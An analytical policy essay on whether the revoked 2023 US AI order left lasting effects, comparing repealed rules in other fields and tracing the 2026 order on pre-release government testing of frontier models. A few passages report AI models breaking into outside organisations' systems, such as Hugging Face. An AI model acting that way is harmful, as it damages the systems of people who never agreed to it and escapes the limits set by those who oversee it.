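Some people in the field have criticised their own side. Chan wrote that many of its governance plans had failed, in ways that showed he had been naive in 2024. He also said that the Trump administration had opposed or revoked many of the developments he had once considered good signs, and he did not claim that these had left hidden benefits. His candour is evidence that not everyone in the field explains away its defeats, though others may be less frank. A motive to exaggerate does not prove exaggeration, and companies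 that dislike regulation have their own reasons to call past rules useless.

### Early wins that do lasting harm

A policy can also leave its supporters worse off than if they had never won it. Anton Leicht, who worked at the AI policy think tank KIRA, considered this possibility in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), a month after Trump's election. He doubted that two years of safety advocacy had made comprehensive legislation by about 2028 much more likely. Advocates had raised awareness, but he expected moderately harmful AI incidents to do that anyway. They had also provoked an organised, well-funded opposition. Critics of California's SB 1047 kept fighting it even after substantial concessions, and Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and which arguments to use.

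Teles and Schmitt describe the same danger in other fields, where early successes can provoke opponents and make later change harder. They add that a modest law can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem and leave campaigners too tired to push for more. Either result could outlast the law.

Leicht also thought advocates had used up trust too early. To justify strict rules against dangers that had not yet appeared, they had to describe those dangers vividly. Policy groups usually added caveats, but officials in short meetings remembered the frightening scenarios. Some overestimated how urgent the risk of AI-designed pathogens was, and advocates who had emphasised that risk lost credibility when later evidence suggested that it was currently limited.

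That kind of damage may not last, because people who lose trust by warning early may regain some of it once the danger becomes real. In 2024 Leicht listed models able to help with large-scale cyberattacks among technologies that did not yet exist. By April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of its hacking ability, and Chan thought people were much more reasonable about concrete dangers like this than about abstract arguments.

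Leicht considered the AI safety institutes the main success of the period, because they had built expertise and respect while mostly staying out of party politics. He would have put more effort into funding and protecting them and less into binding rules. He admitted that his case for waiting is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. Someone who expects that has more reason to act early, even if it causes a backlash.

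#### Did the 2023 order make AI safety partisan?

Jason Green-Lowe's 2025 essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* prompted a discussion of whether the order had tied AI safety to the Democratic Party. One participant thought that advocates had offered technocratic ideas to whoever was in power, and that the Biden administration created "lasting Republican opposition" to a fairly neutral subject merely by beginning to carry them out. Another replied that Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden had supported, noting that Republicans in Congress had just taken an interest in protecting AI whistleblowers.

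An advocate from the Center for AI Policy, a group with its own draft legislation, agreed that the opposition was shallow. Republican staffers he had met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the new administration's position. He still thought it had been careless to push for an order that only one party supported. The order could not stop a risky release, so it would achieve little unless Congress passed stronger laws, and he thought acting without Congress made those laws harder to pass. The order's defender replied that Congress had seemed unlikely to act soon. The defender also argued that the order had brought regulation of AI training closer to the Overton window, and that a company that must report bad results has a strong incentive to avoid them.

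The order's breadth may have made the partisan problem worse. It covered both weapons risks and civil rights, so a Republican who disliked one part had a reason to distrust the rest. Leicht saw something similar in Europe, where safety advocates mainly wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole bill was in danger, they ended up defending it alongside a broad coalition that many right-wing politicians disliked.

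Later events suggest that any partisan damage was neither permanent nor total. Hashim reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who thought Trump's June 2026 order was a mistake, called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" within the administration. So even a Republican White House had a safety contingent that could win an argument. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* describes AI policy under Trump's second administration as an ideological battleground, but notes that all three administrations since 2017 have recognised a need for rules on the government's own use of AI.

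However, Trump's order came about seventeen months after he revoked Biden's, and partisanship could have caused some of that delay. It is difficult to know how much, because many Republicans disliked regulation in general and might have resisted safety rules even if Biden had never signed his order. Sceptics who ask supporters to prove what the 2023 order caused have to meet the same standard when they blame it for polarisation.

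#### Warnings that attract builders

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), published eleven days after the revocation, argues more broadly that people who warn about superintelligent AI end up persuading others to build it. Ben Landau-Taylor belonged to the online community where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. OpenAI's founding team drew explicitly on Yudkowsky's arguments about how powerful AI could become. Landau-Taylor expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did. He thinks the US government will develop AI for military purposes once it is convinced that the technology is too powerful to leave to private companies.

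His argument is especially troubling for reversed policies, because a repeal can remove the restrictions on a technology without removing officials' new interest in it. If the 2023 order convinced some officials that AI mattered to national security, they could still believe it after the reporting duty ended, and act on it in ways the order's supporters would hate.

Several LessWrong commenters were unconvinced by the essay. One objected that few AI policy organisations are trying to pause AI. Most want measures such as more transparency, more safety research and groundwork for international agreements, which could be useful whether or not development slows down. Another estimated that the world spent about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government that came to care about both could multiply safety spending far more easily than capabilities spending.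 A third thought the military might be more careful than Silicon Valley because it is used to thinking about adversaries, but did not find the outcome obvious either way.

The effect of the AI warnings in Landau-Taylor's history is also hard to isolate. The warnings clearly influenced some founders and investors, but the prospect of profit would have drawn people to the field anyway. The government response he predicts is even harder to attribute to the 2023 order, since the commercial success of chatbots gave every government a reason to pay attention to AI.

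### Hard to measure does not mean zero

When the evidence cannot distinguish a large effect from a small one, sceptics cannot assume the effect is zero any more than supporters can assume it is large. Teles and Schmitt suggest that funders judge a whole portfolio of grants over many years, so that good and bad luck partly cancel out. Researchers could similarly compare many places that reversed an AI policy with places that never had one. They would still have to avoid double counting, since several groups may each claim the same success.

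Chan remained hopeful about AI safety in general, partly because most government institutes and company safety teams still existed and many had grown. He also noted that Americans in both parties distrusted AI and large technology companies. But these are weak reasons to think reversed policies leave lasting value. The institutes were still running, and he said the public worried mainly about electricity use and jobs, concerns that hardly depended on the 2023 order.

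He was more pessimistic about AI companies' voluntary promises. The original hope was that companies would halt development if tests revealed dangerous abilities. By 2026 he thought such commitments were unlikely to hold, since several companies had made weaker ones and Anthropic had substantially loosened its own. If companies relax promises they still officially make, a norm that depends on the memory of a revoked order could also fade quickly.

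The sceptical case most weakens claims about the Overton window. These depend on what politicians would have considered reasonable if a policy had never existed, and the people most confident about that are often the policy's old supporters. Claims about copied wording and former officials' careers are less vulnerable because both leave records that anyone can check, whatever the interests of whoever cites them.

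## What repealed laws in other fields left behind

Researchers in other fields have studied what people did after a rule stopped applying to them, often with a comparison group that AI policy lacks. Their results vary widely. Some employers kept changing their workforces for years after a legal duty ended, while many motorcyclists stopped wearing helmets within months of a repeal. The reasons for this difference are more useful for judging the 2023 order than an average of the results would be.

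### How long policies stay in place

A large study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff measures how long policies last, but it is easily mistaken for evidence about what repealed policies leave behind. He traced more than 800 US state policies that voters had narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900. He used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, because a measure that wins 51% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49%. Any later difference between the two groups should then come from the result itself. Passing a measure raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by roughly 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers.

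But the study measures only whether a policy is still in force. If a state repealed a law and every business kept obeying it out of habit, the study would count the law as gone. About one in five of the policies that narrowly passed were no longer in force after a century, and the study doesn't measure what they left behind.

Two of Freitas-Groff's other findings bear on reversed policies. Many proposals that narrowly failed became law later, often within a few years or decades, so the fact that a policy passed after an earlier attempt does not show that the attempt was necessary. He also thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found no evidence that policies changed voters' minds or built up their own support over time, which counts somewhat against the hope that adopting a rule makes it popular. The 2023 order had no chance to fade from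 attention, because Trump promised during his campaign to repeal it.

### Hiring after a legal duty ended

The best evidence that an effect can outlast a rule concerns Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in September 1965. It required companies with sizeable federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Each year, a covered company had to write a plan for each workplace, with goals and timetables wherever it employed too few minority workers. Companies often gain and lose federal contracts, so the duty was temporary for many workplaces.

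In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) studied the employment of Black workers from 1978 to 2004. He compared about 36,000 workplaces that became federal contractors and later stopped with about 160,000 that never held a federal contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. In the contractor group, it then rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the first five years after the affirmative action duty began, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the duty ended. These gains were modest, as Black workers had made up about 13.5% of staff at these workplaces before the duty applied. Growth slowed from about 0.32 points a year just before the duty ended to about 0.17 points a year afterwards.

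Miller found little sign that former contractors kept raising the Black share of their staff because they hoped for another contract. They were about as likely to win a future contract as workplaces that had never held one, and those that did win another showed no more persistence than those that did not. Losing a contract was also a real change for these workplaces. They had grown around the time they became contractors and shrank when they stopped, while the Black share of their staff kept rising.

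Miller's explanation is that the duty pushed employers to become better at judging applicants, which might mean hiring personnel specialists, developing job tests, or building relationships with schools and employment agencies. Much of the cost comes at the start, and the benefits continue after the duty ends. He calls his evidence suggestive and cannot rule out other explanations, such as managers revising their beliefs about Black workers.

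Officials rarely checked whether employers complied. In 2004, a peak year, they reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces, and by 2001 they had barred only 43 companies from federal contracts. Enforcement still seems to have affected the size of the gains, which were substantially larger at workplaces in firms with several sites. Auditors had historically been more likely to examine those workplaces.

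Miller also shows how a poor comparison can hide a lasting effect. Earlier researchers had compared current contractors with non-contractors, but the non-contractors included former contractors whose workforces still reflected the duty. This made the rule's effect look smaller than it was. Someone comparing governments with and without AI rules would make the same mistake by counting those that had repealed their rules among those without.

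His results are a limited guide to repeal, though, because the rule lapsed for one employer at a time while it still covered about a quarter of the US workforce, and no politician told the former contractors that the duty had been wrong. President Trump did not revoke Executive Order 11246 itself until 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked the 2023 order on AI.

The duty's effect may also have disappeared well before then. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, applied a method based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found that winning a contract had no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. If so, by that period the duty no longer had an effect on hiring that could outlast it.

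### Elections after quotas ended

A quota guarantees a result while it applies, so the first election without one is a good test of whether its effects last. In Mumbai, a lottery before each city election decides which seats only women may contest. Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, compared seats open to everyone that had a quota at the previous election with open seats that did not. Women were about five times as likely to win the former quota seats. According to Wikisum's *Bhavnani*, an old set of graduate students' notes on the study, in 2002 women won 21.6% of the open seats that had a quota in 1997 and 3.7% of the other open seats. At least one woman stood in 73% of the former quota seats and in 36% of the rest.

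The seats were chosen by lottery, so differences between neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain the gap. Bhavnani tentatively suggests that the quotas brought in women who could win without them, and that parties learned women could win. The study covers only one later election, so it cannot show how long the effect lasted.

Bhavnani (2016), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, found much less persistence when he studied quotas for India's Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchables, who make up about 16% of the population. He made use of the way officials rounded to whole numbers when they calculated how many state legislature seats to reserve in each district. Because of the rounding, two similar districts could get different numbers of reserved seats for reasons unrelated to local politics. When officials redrew the map in 2008, after more than thirty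 years of quotas under the old one, 34 of the districts he studied lost reserved seats, and he compared them with 245 others.

Once the quotas ended, the share of Scheduled Caste politicians elected would have been only an estimated 2.3 percentage points higher in a district where every seat had been reserved. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −1.4 to 6.0 points. In Mumbai the estimate was 17.9 points, with an interval from 7.0 to 28.8. The Scheduled Caste results are therefore compatible with a small lasting effect, but not with one as large as the Mumbai estimate.

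Most of the politicians who had won under the Scheduled Caste quotas did not stand again. They were on average two years younger than other incumbents, so retirement is an unlikely reason. Party leaders usually choose the candidates, and newspapers reported the disappointment of politicians their parties had dropped. Only 3% of winners were independents, so losing a party's nomination usually ended a politician's chances. Bhavnani could not tell whether party leaders were discriminating, expected voters to discriminate, or thought these politicians had performed badly.

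Quotas also continued in other seats, and parties moved a few of these politicians there. Bhavnani thinks ending all quotas might therefore leave a larger effect, because parties would face pressure to run at least some of these politicians in open seats.

Women's quotas have also had a much weaker effect in many villages than in Mumbai. *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026) covers more than 25,000 village councils in two Indian states over sixteen years. In Rajasthan, women were no more likely to become council head where the post had previously been reserved for women. One estimate was slightly negative, probably because of how officials had rotated the quotas. In Uttar Pradesh, a past quota raised women's chances by 1 to 4 percentage points, from a base of between 15% and 19%. Two rounds of quotas had no more effect than one.

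The researchers telephoned about 1,000 council heads in Rajasthan to find out who was doing the job. For posts reserved for women, only 9% of answered calls reached the elected woman, compared with 76% that reached the elected head in posts without a quota. A male relative answered 85% of the time in the reserved posts, and some husbands and fathers-in-law said openly that they were the real representative. Voters who dealt only with a husband could hardly learn that women governed well, and the women gained little experience that would help them run again. In the city of Jaipur, 32% of answered calls to quota seats reached the elected woman, which fits the larger effect in Mumbai.

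Some rural results are stronger. Motghare (2022), in *Contemporaneous and Lasting effects of Electoral Gender Quotas*, found that women continued to win more village-head elections in the state of Jharkhand after the quotas ended, although the effect did not spread to lower posts on the council.

### Helmets and late parents

In 1997 Arkansas and Texas stopped requiring all motorcyclists to wear helmets. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer (2000), in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas*, compared roadside counts from before and after. Under the old laws, 97% of riders in each state wore a helmet. By May 1998, less than a year after the repeals, 52% did in Arkansas and 66% did in Texas.

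Riders who still wore helmets might have done so even if the laws had never existed. Congress's audit office had concluded in 1991 that laws covering all riders roughly doubled helmet use, which implies that about half of riders would wear one anyway. Against that baseline, the lasting effect was close to zero in Arkansas and perhaps 16 percentage points in Texas. The Texas figure is probably too high, because adults there still had to wear a helmet unless they had taken a rider course or carried medical insurance.

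Measuring too soon can also make a habit look more durable than it is. Among injured riders in Texas, helmet use fell from 91% in the eight months before the partial repeal to 69% in the four months after it, and to 57% in 1998. It also fell among injured young riders, whom the law still covered, so the repeal seems to have done harm by weakening compliance with the part of the law that remained.

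Preusser and colleagues had no control group for helmet use, but such a large and sudden fall is hard to explain except by repeal. Kentucky and Louisiana repealed their laws in 1998 and 1999, and helmet use dropped to around half there too. It doubled in Louisiana after the state brought the law back in 2004.

State governments behaved much like the riders. In 1967 the federal government made a universal helmet law a condition of full highway funding, and by 1975 forty-seven states had one. Congress dropped the penalty that year, and by 1978 half of all states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders. Many states had evidently adopted the laws to keep their funding, and abandoned them once it was no longer at risk. The number of adopters is therefore not enough to show that a norm has passed its tipping point, since by that measure helmet laws would have passed theirs long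 before 1975.

Removing a penalty can also leave behaviour worse than it was before the penalty existed. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks of counting late pickups, they had six randomly chosen centres fine parents 10 shekels (under $3) for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

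Late pickups at the six centres averaged 8.0 a week per centre before the fine, 16.4 while it applied and 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. At the other centres, the averages for the same periods were 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3. The extra lateness therefore began when the fine was introduced and continued after it was cancelled.

Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. Before it, a parent who was often late might have worried about some unspecified consequence, perhaps losing the child's place. The fine suggested that a small charge was the worst that would happen, and parents still believed this after the fine was removed. On this account, a mild rule can do lasting damage if it reveals how little the authority is willing to do.

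The Haifa result comes from ten centres and only four weeks of data after the fine ended, and a later replication did not support it. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, surveyed people about a similar situation. Respondents were less likely to say they would be late when there was a fine, and their answers returned to the original level once it ended. People may act differently when a child is actually waiting, but the study is a good reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general rule.

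### Agencies that outlived Australia's carbon price

In July 2012, Australia began charging large emitters 23 Australian dollars per tonne of greenhouse gas emissions. Parliament repealed the charge two years later, after Tony Abbott won an election promising to "axe the tax". Emissions from electricity generation fell while the charge applied and rose in the year after the repeal, though changes in demand and hydroelectric output also contributed to both movements.

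Some of the agencies that the previous government had created alongside the carbon price survived its repeal. Abbott's government tried to abolish the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, the Climate Change Authority (an advisory body) and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, which invests public money in low-carbon projects. Each had its own statute, so repealing the carbon price did not abolish them, and the government could not get the necessary bills through the Senate. All three outlasted Abbott's time in office.

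Those statutes were never repealed, so their survival does not by itself show that the carbon price had a lasting effect. The Clean Energy Regulator, which administered the price, is better evidence of one. From 2016 it ran the "safeguard mechanism", which set emissions limits for the country's largest industrial sites, and in 2023 a Labor government made those limits much stricter. Staff and systems from the carbon price probably made this easier. But a 2007 law already required companies to report their emissions, and an older renewable-energy regulator already existed, so a government without the carbon price's staff and systems would still have had something to build on.

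### When effects persist

The table sets out how long each rule applied, what people built because of it, how far compliance depended on enforcement, and what followed.

| Rule | Time in force | New routines or skills | Dependence on enforcement | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' hiring duty | From about a year to over nine, depending on the workplace | Probably better ways of judging applicants | Fairly low; few audits | Black share of staff rose another 0.8 points in five years |
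| Women's quotas, Mumbai | One term at a time | Experienced women politicians; parties willing to nominate them | Complete; men could not stand | Women's chances 17.9 points higher |
| Women's quotas, villages in two states | One term at a time | Few where male relatives did the job | Complete | From slightly negative to 4 points higher |
| Scheduled Caste quotas | Over 30 years | Experienced politicians, whom parties often dropped | Complete | 2.3 points higher, possibly zero |
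| Helmet laws | 8 years in Texas, at least 22 in Arkansas | Little beyond the habit | High | Use fell from 97% to 66% and 52% |
| Day-care fine | 12 weeks | None | The fine failed even while it applied | Lateness stayed about twice as high as before |
| Australian carbon price | 2 years | Agencies, staff and systems | High for emissions cuts | Price ended; several agencies survived |

How long a law was in force is a poor predictor of how much of its effect survives repeal. Thirty years of Scheduled Caste quotas had less lasting effect than a single term of women's quotas in Mumbai, and helmet use fell further in Arkansas than in Texas, although the Arkansas law was much older. In Miller's study, the effect did persist more among employers with more experience of contracting. But a short duration does not rule out a lasting effect, since the Black share of staff kept rising even at workplaces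 where the duty had lasted only about a year.

Investment in new routines is a better guide to whether a law's effects outlast its repeal, provided the routine is still useful to the person who has to keep it up. An employer who has learned to pick better applicants benefits each time they hire. A motorcyclist who dislikes helmets may already own one, but still has to put up with wearing it on every ride, and years of practice do little to reduce that dislike.

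Dependence on enforcement explains the helmet results well, as Schauer's view of coercion would predict. It explains the quota results less well, because all the Indian quotas were equally compulsory, yet their lasting effects differed widely. Much seems to have depended on who was free to choose once the compulsion ended. In Mumbai, party leaders and voters had seen women win, and some of those women were ready to run again. By contrast, parties often declined to renominate Scheduled Caste politicians, even after seeing them in office for decades. Skills and experience last longer when the people who control the jobs want to use them.

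### How closely the 2023 order fits

The 2023 order was short-lived, but it lasted at least as long as the duty on some of the employers Miller studied. But the order's parts differed in other ways, so it would be a mistake to expect them all to leave the same kind of legacy.

Reporting to the government is most like wearing a helmet. Compiling a confidential report takes a developer time and brings it little direct benefit, so most developers would probably stop when officials stopped asking. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is more like learning to judge job applicants. A company may spend heavily at first to build a testing team, but the team can then find faults that the company wants to know about anyway, so testing is more likely to continue than reporting. But continued testing may be due more to developers' earlier voluntary commitments than to the order.

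The order's effects inside government depended more on the next administration's choices. Agencies had appointed chief AI officers and hired technical staff. Like the Scheduled Caste politicians, these people had experience that could be of little use to the government unless it kept them on or rehired them.

The day-care study suggests that the lasting effect could also be harmful. If developers sent in thin reports and officials did nothing, the developers would have learned that they could safely take such requests lightly, and they might remember this the next time a government asked. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

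These comparisons justify only rough expectations, because the best-measured cases are the least like a political repeal. In those cases, lotteries, rounding and lost contracts ended the rules for reasons that had little to do with anyone's opinion of them, which let researchers isolate the effects well. A president who revokes an order on his first day also tells companies and officials what he thinks of it, and that may end habits that would have survived a less political repeal. The helmet and carbon-price repeals were political in this way, and in both cases most of the required behaviour weakened, although some institutions lasted in Australia.

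There are also few AI developers, compared with thousands of employers or millions of voters, so one company's decision could change the overall result. AI technology changes so fast that a testing routine from 2024 could be obsolete by 2026 even if nobody had repealed the rule behind it. These seven cases are not a random sample of ended rules, so nobody could use them to calculate how often effects persist. They do suggest that behaviour people find burdensome and get little from will usually fade.

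Most of the studies also measure what people did rather than what later governments enacted, so they provide little evidence about the Overton window or copied wording. Helmet laws offer the closest test of whether governments return to rules they have repealed. Between 1976 and 1983, twenty-eight states repealed their universal helmet laws or limited them to young riders, and by the end of 1992 six of those states had reinstated a universal law. But by the early 1990s only two states had never had a helmet law that covered adults, and one of them, California, adopted its first in 1992. Two states are far too small a comparison group to show whether having had the law before made states quicker to pass it again.

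## Why US government testing of new models returned in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had revoked Biden's 2023 order less than seventeen months earlier. If Biden's order lastingly widened the Overton window, the effect should be visible here, because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's policy and was now adopting an idea that many people associate with it.

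"Return" is a loose description, though, because government testing began under voluntary agreements that the Trump administration renegotiated rather than ended. Those agreements were separate from the 2023 order, which required developers to share the results of their own safety tests but did not have the government run any. Axios had to correct *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) on this point after publication. The main change in 2026 was how much the White House itself was prepared to ask of companies.

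### From the first agreements to an unpublished framework

On 29 August 2024 the testing institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to their major new models before and after public release. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from the institute's parent agency NIST, also describes joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and a plan for the institute and its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST presented the work as building on the 2023 order and the companies' earlier voluntary commitments.

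US policy in 2025 was mostly to leave AI companies alone. The administration's July AI Action Plan called for cutting burdensome rules, and a December order targeted state AI laws, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But the administration kept the testing institute, and the Action Plan gave the institute significant responsibilities, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026).

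In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Two months before, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". White House staff were now working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models.

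On 5 May the testing institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of advanced models that companies had not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do.

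The next day Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order that would allow such models to be released to the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, so the comparison implied a much stronger order than the one from 2023. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the remark inside the administration.

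The White House then planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had been the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks was worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice. According to Görgen, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also spoken to Trump. PBS reported that Trump told reporters the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

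Twelve days later he signed a version that gave the government 30 days with a model before release, instead of the 90 in the draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered this the only substantive difference.

The government soon went beyond inviting companies to take part. In mid-June, according to 高, the Commerce Department's export-control office issued a directive that forced Anthropic to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner's access individually.

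In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. In early August the White House said it had completed the testing framework that the June order called for, but it did not publish the framework.

### What the June order asks for

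Most of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computers. It directs agencies to strengthen their own networks, creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, expands a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, and directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into systems.

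Section 3, which covers new models, gave agencies 60 days for two tasks. One was to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking and to set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models cross the threshold.

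The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will also get it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so officials could have a model well over a month before the public does.

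This section of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. That stops officials from basing a licensing system on this section, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws, such as the export controls used for the directive to Anthropic two weeks later. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a "soft compliance system". She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

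The 2023 order and the June order differ on almost every point that matters to a developer.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Developers had to report | Developers choose whether to take part |
| What the government gets | Results of companies' own tests, plus information on training and security | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Subject | Several security risks, including biological weapons; civil rights and much else in other parts | Hacking ability |
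| Models covered | Public interim threshold of 10^26 operations | Classified threshold based on hacking ability |
| Agencies | Commerce collected the reports | NSA decides which models count; Treasury, the Department of War, and Homeland Security lead; Commerce advises |
| Secrecy | Public rules, confidential reports | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework |

The June order compels developers less than the reporting duty did, but it offers officials access to models, so they can look for dangers that a developer missed or left out. It is also far narrower than the 2023 order, which the Biden White House built around eight principles, of which safety and security were only the first.

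The two differ most in secrecy. Anyone could read the 2023 order's thresholds and work out whether a model met them. The testing institute also published some of its results. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) gives the example of a report on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also quotes an official saying that the document was unclassified but that this was no reason to broadcast it. People briefed at the White House on 4 August outlined the contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.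 While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

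### Two explanations and how to test them

One explanation for the June order is that the 2023 order, and the institute and agreements that followed it, made government testing familiar and workable. If so, the White House would not have issued any order on testing new models by the end of 2026 without them. The other explanation is that new hacking abilities would have led the White House to issue such an order anyway.

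Much of the evidence fits both explanations. The order came within two months of Mythos, but supporters of the groundwork explanation also expect a policy to return when something alarming happens, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows suggests. Axios observed in May that many of the ideas under discussion were already in the 2023 order, and Techdirt accused the administration of scrapping something useful and then rebuilding a sloppier version. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the earlier order shaped the later one, because testing models before release is an obvious idea.

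Researchers use *process tracing* to explain a single event when, as here, there is no comparison group. They work out how the event would have come about under each explanation, then look for evidence they would expect under one explanation but not the other.

If earlier policy made the June order possible, the officials who wrote it must have relied on something left over from that policy. Political scientists call this kind of prediction a "hoop test", meaning that an explanation is ruled out if it fails. Passing the test would give this explanation only weak support, because any sensible official uses what is available.

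A memo in which a drafter wrote that the White House would never have proposed testing without the institute's experience would pass a "smoking gun" test and come close to proving the groundwork explanation. The lack of such a memo is only weak evidence against that explanation, because internal memos rarely become public so soon.

### Existing agreements and staff

The groundwork explanation passes the hoop test. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the process in the order "did not come out of nowhere" and would have extended the institute's agreements mainly by adding coordination between agencies. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Jenner & Block, similarly says that the signed text builds in some ways on existing voluntary arrangements, including those agreements. The request was also familiar to OpenAI and Anthropic by 2026, because they had agreed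 in 2024 to share unreleased models with the government.

The order's treatment of the institute is harder to reconcile with the groundwork explanation, since the text never mentions the institute. It lists NIST's director only among the officials whom the lead departments must consult, and it gives the central decision to the NSA. Görgen describes a struggle between the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department over who controls testing, and says the institute deleted the details of its May agreements from its website within days. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

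The NSA is decades older than the 2023 order and would have employed hacking experts without it. If the NSA could do the testing, the institute's experience was useful but probably not essential. But the lead does not always go to the agency with the most relevant skill, so the choice may reflect who won an argument in Washington more than whose work made testing possible.

Some of the credit for the agreements also belongs to Britain, the EU and the Trump administration. The Biden administration set up government testing to mirror similar institutes in Britain and the EU, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the Trump administration chose to continue it.

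### Drafting history and stated reasons

Parts of the administration may have been interested in testing AI before the release of Mythos, which would count against the simplest version of the capabilities explanation, that the release caused the interest. By early May the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, had a well-advanced plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI, and one of Axios' two sources said the work had started before Mythos was released.

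But this account comes from one anonymous source, and the plan covered AI that federal, state and local governments would use themselves. Checking software before buying it is much more ordinary than examining a product before it goes on sale. Models had also been getting better at hacking for some time before Mythos, so an early start does not show that the interest came from Biden's policy.

Section 3 may also have a source outside government. Frazier and Rozenshtein say that it resembles a proposal for a "kick the tires" period before release, which Frazier had published with Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House. Frazier has an obvious interest in the resemblance, and he does not say that officials copied the idea. If they did, the groundwork explanation would also require that Frazier and Ball got the idea from the testing that began in 2024.

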